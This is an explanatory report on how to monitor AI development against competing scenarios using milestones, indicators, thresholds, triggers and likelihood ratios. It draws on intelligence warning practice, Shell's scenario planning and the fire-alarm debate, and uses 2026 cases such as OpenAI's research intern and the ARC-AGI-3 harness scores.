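# Milestones, indicators and triggers for monitoring AI development against scenarios

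## Scenarios, forecasts and why they are monitored

Monitoring AI development against scenarios means describing several ways AI could develop, choosing in advance which observations would favor one scenario over another, and checking for them regularly, so that people can change their plans while doing so still helps. Military intelligence services and an oil company worked out much of the method decades before anyone applied it to AI.

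Monitoring depends on distinguishing forecasts from scenarios. A forecast gives a probability or a date for a stated outcome, such as a 30 percent chance of a recession next year. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to prepare for that future and not necessarily to predict it. Events can prove a dated forecast wrong, but a scenario that never comes about may still have been worth writing if the danger was real and the preparation did not take too many resources.

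Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. Wack (1985) pointed out in *Scenarios* that forecasters usually assume tomorrow's world will be much like today's. That assumption can hold for years, but it fails at turning points, when a company most needs help. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. This is a fair criticism of single-number projections, but a weaker one of a forecaster who would have given a recession, say, a one-in-four chance, since a client could have planned for that.

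*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people planning for AI use forecasts and scenarios together. It treats forecasts as a way to help structure scenarios, much as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Language models drafted most of the study for RAND, a US research organization, and its human authors checked and revised it.

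Wack's advice applies most strongly under deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what probabilities to attach to the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association of professionals in the field, adds disagreement about which consequences to consider. By contrast, a gambler throwing dice knows the possible outcomes and their odds, and an insurer can estimate the odds from past records.

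AI fits the definition well. Researchers who look at the same data disagree about whether current methods will keep improving with scale, and about how much AI could speed up its own development. Their forecast dates are also far apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labor was 2116. Full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, which may explain some of the 69-year gap, but how a question is framed can by itself shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. Researchers also disagree about which outcomes to consider. Some doubt that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, is a single event that anyone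 could date, because AI systems are expert at some tasks and poor at closely related ones.

Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that, in such conditions, policy advice that relies on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. But people who cannot agree on how likely a scenario is can sometimes agree on what they would expect to see if it were unfolding, and monitoring requires only the second kind of agreement.

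### A river town with a flood plan

Wack used the Ganges to explain how part of the future can be settled before anyone feels its effects. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper river, the flood reaches Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Anyone in Benares who hears about the rain can therefore predict the flood days before it arrives.

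Now take an invented town on such a river. Its council has two scenarios for the season: the embankment holds, or the water comes over it. The council also has a mitigation plan, meaning a set of measures to prevent or limit harm, with their timing. A *milestone* is a defined event on the path to a larger outcome, which either has or has not happened: the reservoir upstream has begun to spill. An *indicator* is something people observe repeatedly because its value bears on which scenario is unfolding, or how fast. Here it is the water level at a gauge upstream. (Some authors say "signpost" for this.)

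A *threshold* is the value of an indicator that is taken to mark a change, such as six meters at the gauge. A threshold requires no action until a *trigger* links it in advance to a decision, a decision-maker and a deadline. For example, if the gauge passes six meters, the mayor orders people out of the low streets within four hours. The council might add a *reassessment trigger* at five meters, which would only require it to meet and review the plan.

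*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. News of the same rain gives Benares about a week's warning and Rishikesh two days at most, so a three-day evacuation would work only in Benares.

Some signs are not informative enough to include in the plan. A reading of six meters upstream might be twenty times as probable in a week that ends in a flood as in one that does not. This figure of twenty is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is under one scenario than under another. Dark clouds hang over the town in most monsoon weeks, whether or not there is a flood, so their likelihood ratio is close to one and a council would learn almost nothing by tracking them.

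### The same terms applied to AI

Some terms are specific to AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Training compute is the amount of computation used to make a model. Sarma and colleagues rate its growth among the more robust signals, though they warn that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and its GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In December 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, put the 50 percent time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.

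Two scenarios differ in how fast AI improves once it can do much of the work of AI researchers. In the gradual scenario, AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and each advance reaches users and has visible effects before the next large one. In the rapid scenario, a feedback loop inside a company compresses years of progress into months or weeks, before outsiders see much of it.

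AI research automation, meaning the share of AI research and development that AI systems do or the speed-up they cause, is an obvious indicator for telling the scenarios apart. As a threshold, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. They also suggest a milestone, an AI system that can complete multiweek software engineering projects on its own.

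Each of these examples outlines a reassessment trigger but is less complete than the mayor's instructions. None specifies who must do the revising or by when. The most informative data on AI research automation also belong to the companies doing the research. A high reading is ambiguous too, because companies may need more automation merely to keep progress at its present pace. In that case, a reading of 50 percent would be fairly probable under the gradual scenario as well, and its likelihood ratio would be lower than it looks.

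A *crux* is a question whose answer would bring two disputants' views closer together. Research automation is a good candidate for a crux between people who expect gradual change and people who expect rapid change. To test this, one could ask both sides for a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one outcome if another occurs. For example, each side could estimate the probability that a year's worth of progress would follow within three months if the automated share of research passed 50 percent. If both sides' estimates are close to the probabilities they currently give that outcome, the threshold is of little use to either of them.

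### Origins in intelligence and oil

Indicator lists date from the early Cold War. After Pearl Harbor, US officials no longer expected wars to begin with a declaration, and from about 1948 the intelligence agencies listed actions the Soviet Union might take before attacking. Cynthia Grabo, an intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, described the method in a classified textbook of the early 1970s. The shorter public version, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), gives three sources for a list's items: logic and long historical precedent, knowledge of the adversary's military doctrine, and the adversary's behavior in a recent war or crisis. Grabo valued the last highly, because "no amount of theory replaces the observance of actual performance."

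She had modest expectations of the lists. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions listed, and collectors will detect fewer still. Indicators were also poor guides to timing. Analysts once sorted them into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but abandoned these categories when experience contradicted them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20–21, 1968 had moved to the border on May 7–8 and waited there for more than three months. The same kinds of preparation for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

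Analysts also had to get people to listen to their warnings. Grabo recalls a meeting at which someone said that analysts using indicators had foreseen both North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and China's later entry into the war. A newcomer replied that they could not have done a very good job, because no one believed them. The claim that analysts foresaw these events is a practitioner's own, so it deserves some skepticism. A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) lists communication as one of three core definitions of warning, along with mission and mindset.

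Officials who do listen may still wait for an unmistakable sign. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article on Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War, calls such a sign an inadequate planning tool and describes a meeting in which US officers tried to define one. After more than 90 minutes, each officer had disputed the others' definitions.

Scenarios have a separate origin. According to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's profile of Wack in strategy+business, the analyst Herman Kahn began telling short stories at RAND in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and the screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenarios". Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took up the idea at Shell. Managers could draw no strategy from their first set of four scenarios, which combined obvious uncertainties such as high or low growth.

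Shell's planning team looked for developments that were already settled. It studied the oil-producing countries one by one and concluded that none had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the proceeds. It expected countries with more revenue than they could use to hold oil back sooner or later, which would make prices jump. The team presented this to Shell's top management in September 1972 and predicted the disruption for 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. According to strategy+business, the planners had warned that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13.

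This is the most famous success in scenario planning, but by Wack's own account no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were really acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warning success lies on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Shell in 1973 belongs somewhere in the middle, because it was right about the event, about two years out on the date, and only partly prepared. The planners also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon.

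Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner who co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network, made indicators a standard part of scenario planning. In the last of the eight steps in his book *The Art of the Long View*, as summarized by the management-training site Mind Tools, planners choose a few indicators to watch so that they learn as soon as possible which scenario is closest to actual events. His talk *The Art of the Long View for Large Organizations* (Schwartz, 2011) distinguishes monitoring, the regular review of trends already on the list, from scanning, a broad search for new ones. An organization needs both, because indicators chosen to tell existing scenarios apart may not reveal developments that fall outside all of them.

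### From scenario to revised plan

A scenario contains a causal story, for example that rain fills the tributaries and the tributaries raise the river. That story implies signs that somebody can observe. Planners set a threshold for one of those signs and tie it to a decision that revises the plan.

The process can fail at any step. The officers in the 90-minute argument never got past the threshold. Shell's planners had a sound causal story, but most of the company did not act on it. Kleiner describes a failure at the first step, in a scenario exercise he ran for an internet service provider during the dot-com bubble. Three of its four scenarios were highly optimistic. In the fourth, which the group called "Gruel," venture capital for internet companies dried up. He could not get his clients to take much notice of it, so they built no cash reserves, and the company no longer exists.

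### Why AI is a hard case

One difficulty in monitoring AI development is its speed. Between November 17 and December 11, 2025, four leading AI developers released major new models, each of which briefly took top positions on benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment first published in January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because capabilities were advancing too quickly for its yearly schedule. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions, and that monitoring should track many indicators in real time, as quantitative finance does. However, faster monitoring does not lengthen the time between a warning sign and the development it signals. On the shortest timelines that Sarma and colleagues consider, the most consequential decisions may have to be made before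 the evidence is available.

The other difficulty is that there is no past case to learn from. A town sets its six-meter mark from earlier floods, and US analysts refined their indicator lists after watching the Soviet army prepare to enter Czechoslovakia. Neither AGI nor the kind of AI catastrophe that worries planners most has occurred, so nobody can check which signs come before them or how often those signs are false alarms. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past failures. Forecasters may do well on short-term, well-specified questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but that does not guarantee accuracy about AGI.

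Grabo draws indicator lists from three sources: logic, military doctrine and the record of actual performance. The record is therefore missing for the outcome that matters most. Knowledge of how AI companies work can partly replace doctrine, though much of it is secret. The remaining source is logic, which here means the causal story, and experts disagree about it. Someone who expects a feedback loop in AI research will watch the share of research that AI does, while someone who expects shortages of hardware or data to hold progress back may see that share rise for years without changing their mind. There is no earlier case to show which of them is interpreting the indicator correctly.

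## Milestones and how they are chosen

Nobody has seen AGI arrive before, so people have to choose milestones by working backward from a causal story of how it might arrive. A usable milestone has three parts: an event, a test that settles whether the event has happened, and a claim about what the event leads to. In the river town, the event is that the reservoir upstream has begun to spill, and the test is whether the dam keeper can see water going over the spillway. The claim is that a spill makes a flood downstream more likely within days. Without a test, people can argue indefinitely about whether the event has happened. They also need the claim to know why the event matters.

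Unlike a milestone, an indicator is never completed. It is measured repeatedly and can rise or fall, as when a gauge reads five meters on Monday and four on Tuesday. A benchmark score is a single reading of an indicator. It can serve as the test for a milestone once someone has fixed the benchmark version, the required score and the testing conditions, but the claim about the milestone's consequences has to come from another source. Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, also date their milestones, which makes each dated milestone a forecast too.

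### Asking experts what is missing

By 2020, several surveys had asked experts when machines would match humans, and several projects were tracking AI progress. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone found both of limited use to planners, because the surveys didn't explain why experts disagreed or what would change their minds, and the trackers didn't identify which measurements mattered most. They proposed a way to pick out a few milestones worth watching, which they called canaries after the birds that once warned coal miners of bad air. Their *Artificial Canaries* (2021) extended the method.

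One way to choose milestones is to start by naming an event of concern, such as the automation of half of all jobs, and then interview experts. The interviewers ask about the limitations of current AI because machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI but do know where today's methods fail, and psychologists know which human capacities machines lack. The interviewers then restate each limitation as a milestone. For example, "networks need far too many examples" becomes "a network learns from a few examples."

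Next, a group of experts from different fields draws a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely, though it need not guarantee it. The experts argue about the arrows and vote where they cannot agree.

Finally, they look for milestones that underlie many others. In the 2020 version, these are the points with the most outgoing arrows. The 2021 version adds bottlenecks, which are milestones that lie on every path to something important.

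### Six invented milestones

Suppose the event of concern is an AI system running a chemistry laboratory for a month without help, and interviews have produced six milestones.

| Milestone | Makes more likely | Arrows out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: the system keeps and corrects its own notes for a month | Planning, error-spotting, hypotheses | 3 |
| Planning: it divides a long project into workable steps | Unaided experiment | 1 |
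| Error-spotting: it notices when an experiment has failed | Unaided experiment | 1 |
| Hypotheses: it proposes explanations that chemists think worth testing | Unaided experiment | 1 |
| Instruments: it operates the laboratory's equipment | Unaided experiment | 1 |
| Unaided experiment: it takes one experiment from question to result | The month-long run | 1 |

A planner who chooses canaries by counting outgoing arrows would pick memory, while one who uses the bottleneck rule would pick the unaided experiment, which has only one outgoing arrow but lies on every path to the month-long run. Memory comes early, so it gives more lead time, but a system could have an excellent memory for years and still be useless in a laboratory. An unaided experiment is much stronger evidence that the month-long run is coming, but it may leave very little time to prepare.

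The result is also sensitive to small changes. Suppose a chemist points out that a system operating the instruments will gather its own data, which should help it spot errors and form hypotheses. Those two new arrows give instruments three, level with memory. Or suppose someone splits planning into "plans a week's work" and "plans a month's work," with an arrow from memory to each. Memory now has four arrows, although nobody has learned anything new about it, because arrow counts depend partly on how finely the experts divided the list.

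### What 25 experts named

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence," which they defined as AI that performs like an average human adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant work. A footnote in the 2020 paper instead describes it as the ability to do every task better than human workers, which is much more demanding. They drew on interviews with 25 people: nine in machine learning, five computer scientists specializing in AI, three philosophers of mind and AI, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The interviewers asked, among other things, what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do.

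The answers became a list of 34 milestones. Some were fairly concrete, such as reading comprehension, answering open-ended questions about an image, and developing mathematical proofs. Others were broad, such as common sense, causal reasoning, learning continually as new data arrives, and conscious perception.

The 2020 graph produced two canaries. The first was the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations, which, according to the 2020 paper, would underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The second was flexible memory itself, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. In the paper's account, a system needs this ability before it can cope with changing data, or plan when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. The 2021 paper added a third canary, the use of concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as another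 person's intentions.

These results are weaker than the number of interviews suggests, and Cremer and Whittlestone were open about why. The 25 experts supplied the list, but the two researchers drew the arrows. They did not weight the links by strength, and they called the graph only one of many possible mappings. They also kept each interviewee's wording, so several of the 34 entries may describe the same problem. Such overlap would affect the count of arrows, because the symbol-like canary combines the arrows of at least three entries (representation, variable binding and disentanglement).

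They also raised problems that would remain even if a full panel of experts had drawn the graph. Machine learning researchers may overrate the areas they work on, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. A more varied panel would probably find more of the relevant milestones but have more trouble agreeing on one map. A list of key missing capabilities is also a research agenda, so publishing it could speed up the progress it was meant to warn about. Finally, the method depends on some delay between a canary and what follows it, but they wrote that in some cases reaching one could lead to very rapid progress on the rest.

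They still preferred an imperfect map to none, since the realistic alternative was each scholar's private guess. They also suggested a low bar for canaries, because missing an important milestone is worse than watching a few irrelevant ones. A low bar is reasonable when a canary only directs attention, but less so when reaching one commits somebody to an expensive measure.

### The list six years later

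AI has now reached several of the 34 milestones. Models write grammatical prose, summarize long documents and answer questions about photographs, which meets the milestones for grammar, reading comprehension and visual question answering. There is also strong evidence that AI has reached the milestone for mathematical reasoning. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

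Other milestones are harder to judge. Continual learning in the sense the experts meant is probably still missing, because a released model's internal weights generally stay fixed while people use it, but systems that keep notes and look them up later partly serve the same purpose. Common sense and causal reasoning have no agreed threshold for success, and conscious perception has no accepted test.

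The canaries did poorly as warnings. If grammar and mathematics depend on symbol-like representations, language models must have acquired these at some point, but nobody could have said when, because the milestone had no test. If the models manage without such representations, the arrows from them to grammar and mathematics were wrong. An observer in 2022 could not tell which was true, and was better off watching the supposedly downstream milestones, which people could at least check. Flexible memory has the same problem, since people disagree about whether a model that searches its own notes has it.

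A narrower event would have helped. In their other illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone considered the manipulation of voters by social media bots. They proposed interviewing people who run online political campaigns, because campaigners know what limits the bots. They might answer that people stop chatting once they realize they are talking to a machine, and a researcher can measure how long people keep chatting.

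### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026 for the intern and March 2028 for a more capable "automated AI researcher." OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days.

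This milestone has an event and an implied claim, since OpenAI presents the intern as a step toward the automated researcher, but its test is weak. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, over half of the agents' successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, which allows human direction. But the definition sets no limit on that direction, so it doesn't distinguish a system that needs only instructions from one that needs intervention in most of the long tasks it completes.

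The figure is also easy to misread because it covers only successful tasks. If, say, 60 percent of tasks succeeded and half of those needed help, the agents would have completed only 30 percent of all tasks unaided. It also covers tasks of several hours, while the definition extends to tasks of several days, which presumably need more help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that another number that drew attention, 3.1 workdays of agent labor, measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

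Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. The objection is serious even if every number is accurate, because a company with that much control over a target will probably announce success on time in most scenarios. Suppose the probability of that announcement is 90 percent in the rapid scenario and 70 percent in the gradual one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, and someone who had thought the two scenarios equally likely should raise the probability of the rapid one only to 56 percent, a smaller change than a missed deadline would have justified.

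### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In the other case, the ARC Prize Foundation runs the test, not OpenAI. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half a percent. On September 3, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

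Both scores came from the same model, run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, keeps track of earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The higher score came from a "provider adapter" harness, which has features designed by OpenAI to manage what information stays available to the model as it works.

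OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3," meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. The Next Web ran a piece titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, disputed that Astra was AGI.

A milestone of "50 percent on ARC-AGI-3" had been reached on both harnesses, but a milestone of "90 percent" had been reached on only one. Which harness should count depends on the claim attached to the milestone. The standard harness is the right one for judging whether models are getting better at handling unfamiliar problems, because it holds the surrounding software constant. If the claim is about what an AI company can now make its systems do, the higher score should count, because the company will use its own software. The second question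 is usually more pressing for people worried about dangerous capabilities.

The other disagreement is about the claim itself, and no choice of harness can settle it. Even a perfect score shows only that the system can solve these environments. Whether that ability leads to AGI depends on whether the causal story is correct, which people disputed before anyone ran the test.

### Rules for settling whether a milestone has occurred

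Specifying in advance what counts as the system, how much human help it may receive, how often it must succeed, and who decides whether the milestone has been met could have prevented most of the confusion in these two cases. A stricter version of the research-intern milestone might read as follows.

> An AI system, using any software its developer chooses, completes at least 80 percent of 50 research tasks that each took a skilled researcher two to four days. It gets no human help after receiving the instructions. Researchers outside the company choose the tasks beforehand and judge the results.

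To use made-up numbers for illustration, if such a result had a 60 percent chance of occurring by a given date in the rapid scenario and a 20 percent chance in the gradual one, the likelihood ratio would be three. Someone who started at even odds and saw the result by that date would raise their probability of the rapid scenario to 75 percent, a much larger change than OpenAI's announcement justified.

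Strict rules are hard to apply because outside judges need access to systems that companies keep secret, and judging 50 multiday tasks may take too long in a fast-moving scenario. The rules should also state beforehand which reading applies when the evidence is mixed. If acting too late would be worse than acting too early, the more alarming reading should apply. Even when the test is perfectly clear, the milestone may not mean what people expected when they chose it, and the best-known argument against relying on milestones starts from this problem.

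### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) in response to people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety. They expected some later event to show them when to begin, and he argued that no such event would come.

1. People who see signs of danger hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. A student alone responded 75 percent of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10 percent of the time.
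2. A fire alarm overcomes this by creating common knowledge: everyone knows about the alarm and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody loses face by leaving. It does so even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.
3. Signs that a technology is close are ambiguous until very late, even to the people building it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.
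4. The timing of a breakthrough depends on the few people who know most. Everyone else judges by their own knowledge and by how hard the work feels with current tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard.
5. Any impressive result has a deflating explanation. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Without records from many civilizations that built AGI, nobody can show which results are the reliable signs.

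He concluded that there will be no sign everyone agrees on before a working AGI exists, and that people who wait for such a sign will wait until it is too late.

The historical step in the argument has the least support. Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were so wrong, and two such cases cannot show how often experts miss what is coming. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, and his point is that the statement sounds the same whether it is true or false. He had somewhat better evidence from a conference panel whose members had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered, tentatively, which suggests that the panelists had hardly any milestones to support their confident view. One answer was a score of 80 or 90 percent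 on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored between 50 and 60 percent, and within months a new result reached about 70 percent.

The conclusion is easier to defend than it may appear, because it holds warnings to a standard of universal agreement, which very few warnings of anything meet. The American officers who spent 90 minutes trying to define an unambiguous sign of war failed, even though they were all on the same side.

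### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, accepted that embarrassment makes people too cautious about showing caution, but disagreed about what follows, starting with how fire alarms work (Grace, 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing fire alarm, people surrounded by unconcerned actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left readily when a person in a safety vest told them to. Her evidence is a mixture of videos, tweets and recollection, and she admits to some confusion about the statistics on fires. It shows that alarms often fail to free people to act in the way Yudkowsky describes, but not how often.

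She suspects that alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and give nervous people an impersonal reason to leave. In schools and dormitories, they also signal that an authority expects everyone to leave, so going outside no longer looks like fear. All of these can work gradually, without a single dramatic moment.

On her account, people respond to most dangers without an alarm. A few become worried early and put up with the embarrassment, others look into it, and concern grows along with the evidence. Her examples include the ozone layer, where a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported a hypothesis that smaller groups were already investigating, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. She thinks this process makes progress but isn't healthy. She advises someone who had been doing nothing about AI to read the available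 signs while correcting for the pull toward nonchalance. She does not think the lack of an alarm is in itself a reason to rush to act.

Her most useful observation for monitoring is that people build fire alarms. Somebody chose how much smoke would set off the siren and taught everyone what to do when it sounded. A person who writes such a rule for others well before any fire does not look frightened.

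### How people responded in September 2026

The research intern and the ARC-AGI-3 scores were a modest test of both arguments. Yudkowsky's argument about agreement held up well. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* described the intern as a tool for "menial tasks." In a blog post, *Research acceleration* (2026), the developer Simon Willison joked that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI." The ARC-AGI-3 result was almost immediately attributed to the harness, which made it seem less impressive. OpenAI had announced the intern's deadline eleven months earlier, but people still had not agreed on what its arrival would mean.

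But some people acted without agreement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the same weekend calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Yudkowsky had predicted that the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against such worries when only the last piece was missing. Nobody knows whether 2026 is that late, so the prediction has not failed, but it looks less likely to come true than it did in 2017. Pachocki's essay better fits Grace's suggestion that a respected person's public concern works more like an alarm than a technical result does, because that person takes responsibility for the judgment.

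The milestone should not be credited with prompting the essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, who sees internal results every day and did not need the company's announcement to learn of them. People outside OpenAI had only the announcement and could reasonably disagree about it.

Yudkowsky is therefore probably right that no milestone will be self-explanatory, and Grace is right that people can act anyway. Her reply leaves open whether they will act in time. Concern about the ozone layer could build over years because the damage did too. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on equal terms rose from half a percent to 62.7 percent between March and September, and concern that builds gradually may be too slow for progress at that speed. This makes alarms built in advance more attractive, because people can then argue about what a milestone means before it occurs.

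## Indicators and what they say about competing scenarios

To argue about a milestone or an indicator reading before it occurs, people have to say how much it would surprise them in each scenario. The likelihood ratio expresses the difference as a number, and Bayes' rule shows how far that number should change their beliefs.

### The odds form of Bayes's rule

Let F be a fast scenario, S a slow one and E an observation, and suppose for now that exactly one of F and S is true. P(F | E) means the probability of F given E. Bayes's rule gives the probability of each scenario after the observation:

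> P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E)
>
> P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the observation:

> P(F | E) / P(S | E) = (P(E | F) / P(E | S)) × (P(F) / P(S))

The second-to-last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the last is the odds on the fast scenario before the observation. Their product is the new odds. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

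A hypothetical analyst gives the fast scenario a 30 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 7. She then learns that AI developers have halved the time between major releases. She had thought this 80 percent probable in the fast scenario and 40 percent probable in the slow one, so the likelihood ratio is two. Her odds double to 6 to 7, and her probability rises to about 46 percent.

The next week an AI system beats the world's best programmers in a televised contest. This is far more striking, but she had given it a probability of 95 percent in one scenario and 90 percent in the other. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so on its own this event would have raised her 30 percent to only about 31 percent.

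Signs that fail to appear are evidence too. If no AI had won the contest, the probabilities of that result would have been 5 percent and 10 percent, and her 30 percent would have fallen to about 18 percent. So the contest was worth watching mainly for the small chance that no AI would win. Someone who logs only events that happen will miss this evidence. Every sign also needs a date, since otherwise nobody can say that it has failed to appear.

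The 80 and 40 percent figures are guesses. If the analyst had chosen 70 and 50, her estimate after the first sign would have been about 38 percent instead of 46. It's worth trying a few such pairs before acting on the answer.

### Two signs with one cause

Suppose the analyst was also watching for a fall in the hiring of junior programmers, again with probabilities of 80 and 40 percent. If both signs appear and she doubles the odds twice, she gets 12 to 7, or 63 percent.

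That would be correct if, within each scenario, the first sign gave no information about the second. But suppose both came from the release of one much better coding model, which let developers ship products sooner and hire fewer people. Once she had seen the faster releases she should have expected the fall in hiring anyway, with a probability of perhaps 95 percent in the fast scenario and 85 percent in the slow one. Writing A for the first sign and B for the second, the correct ratio for the pair is:

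> (P(A | F) / P(A | S)) × (P(B | A and F) / P(B | A and S))

The second factor is now about 1.12, and she should stop at 49 percent.

Treating related indicators as independent quickly leads to overconfidence. Suppose an analyst gives a scenario a 30 percent probability, then sees ten indicators that are each twice as likely under that scenario as under the alternative. Treating them as independent would raise her estimate to 99.8 percent, even though all ten may reflect a single coding model. AI monitoring is especially prone to this error because one release can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks in the same week.

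### From a causal story to a table of signs

An exercise that derives indicators from scenarios can follow five steps.

1. Write each scenario as a causal story, with every step leading to the next. For example, a shortage of chips stops developers from training larger models, so they compete by making existing models cheaper.
2. For each step, list what an outsider could observe, and by what date. Here the signs might be rising chip prices, no growth in the largest training runs, and falling prices for AI services.
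3. Make a table with the signs in rows and the scenarios in columns. In each cell, estimate the probability that the sign appears by its date if that scenario is true.
4. Strike out rows in which the numbers are nearly equal. Falling prices for AI services would probably go, because better algorithms would also lower prices in a fast scenario.
5. Give each remaining sign a source and a checking interval. A statistic that comes out once a year is of little use for a danger with six months' lead time.

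The third step is easy to do badly. People who work down a column check whether each indicator fits the scenario, and it nearly always does, because they took the indicator from that scenario. Working across a row forces them to ask how often the indicator would appear if the scenario were false.

### How intelligence analysts check their indicators

Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, made checking each piece of evidence against every hypothesis central to his "analysis of competing hypotheses." In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he compared poor evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

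Sarah Miller Beebe and Randolph Pherson taught a version for future events in *Cases in Intelligence Analysis* (2012), a casebook for trainee analysts. Analysts assign each indicator a "home" scenario, in which they expect to see it. They then rate how likely it would be in each of the other scenarios, from highly likely to highly unlikely. An indicator earns more points the less likely it is in the other scenarios. The analysts add up the points, discard the low scorers, and look for new indicators for any scenario that has lost most of its indicators. In related work, Pherson and Heuer add that collectors must be able to observe an indicator, different analysts should read it the same way, and it should stay comparable over time.

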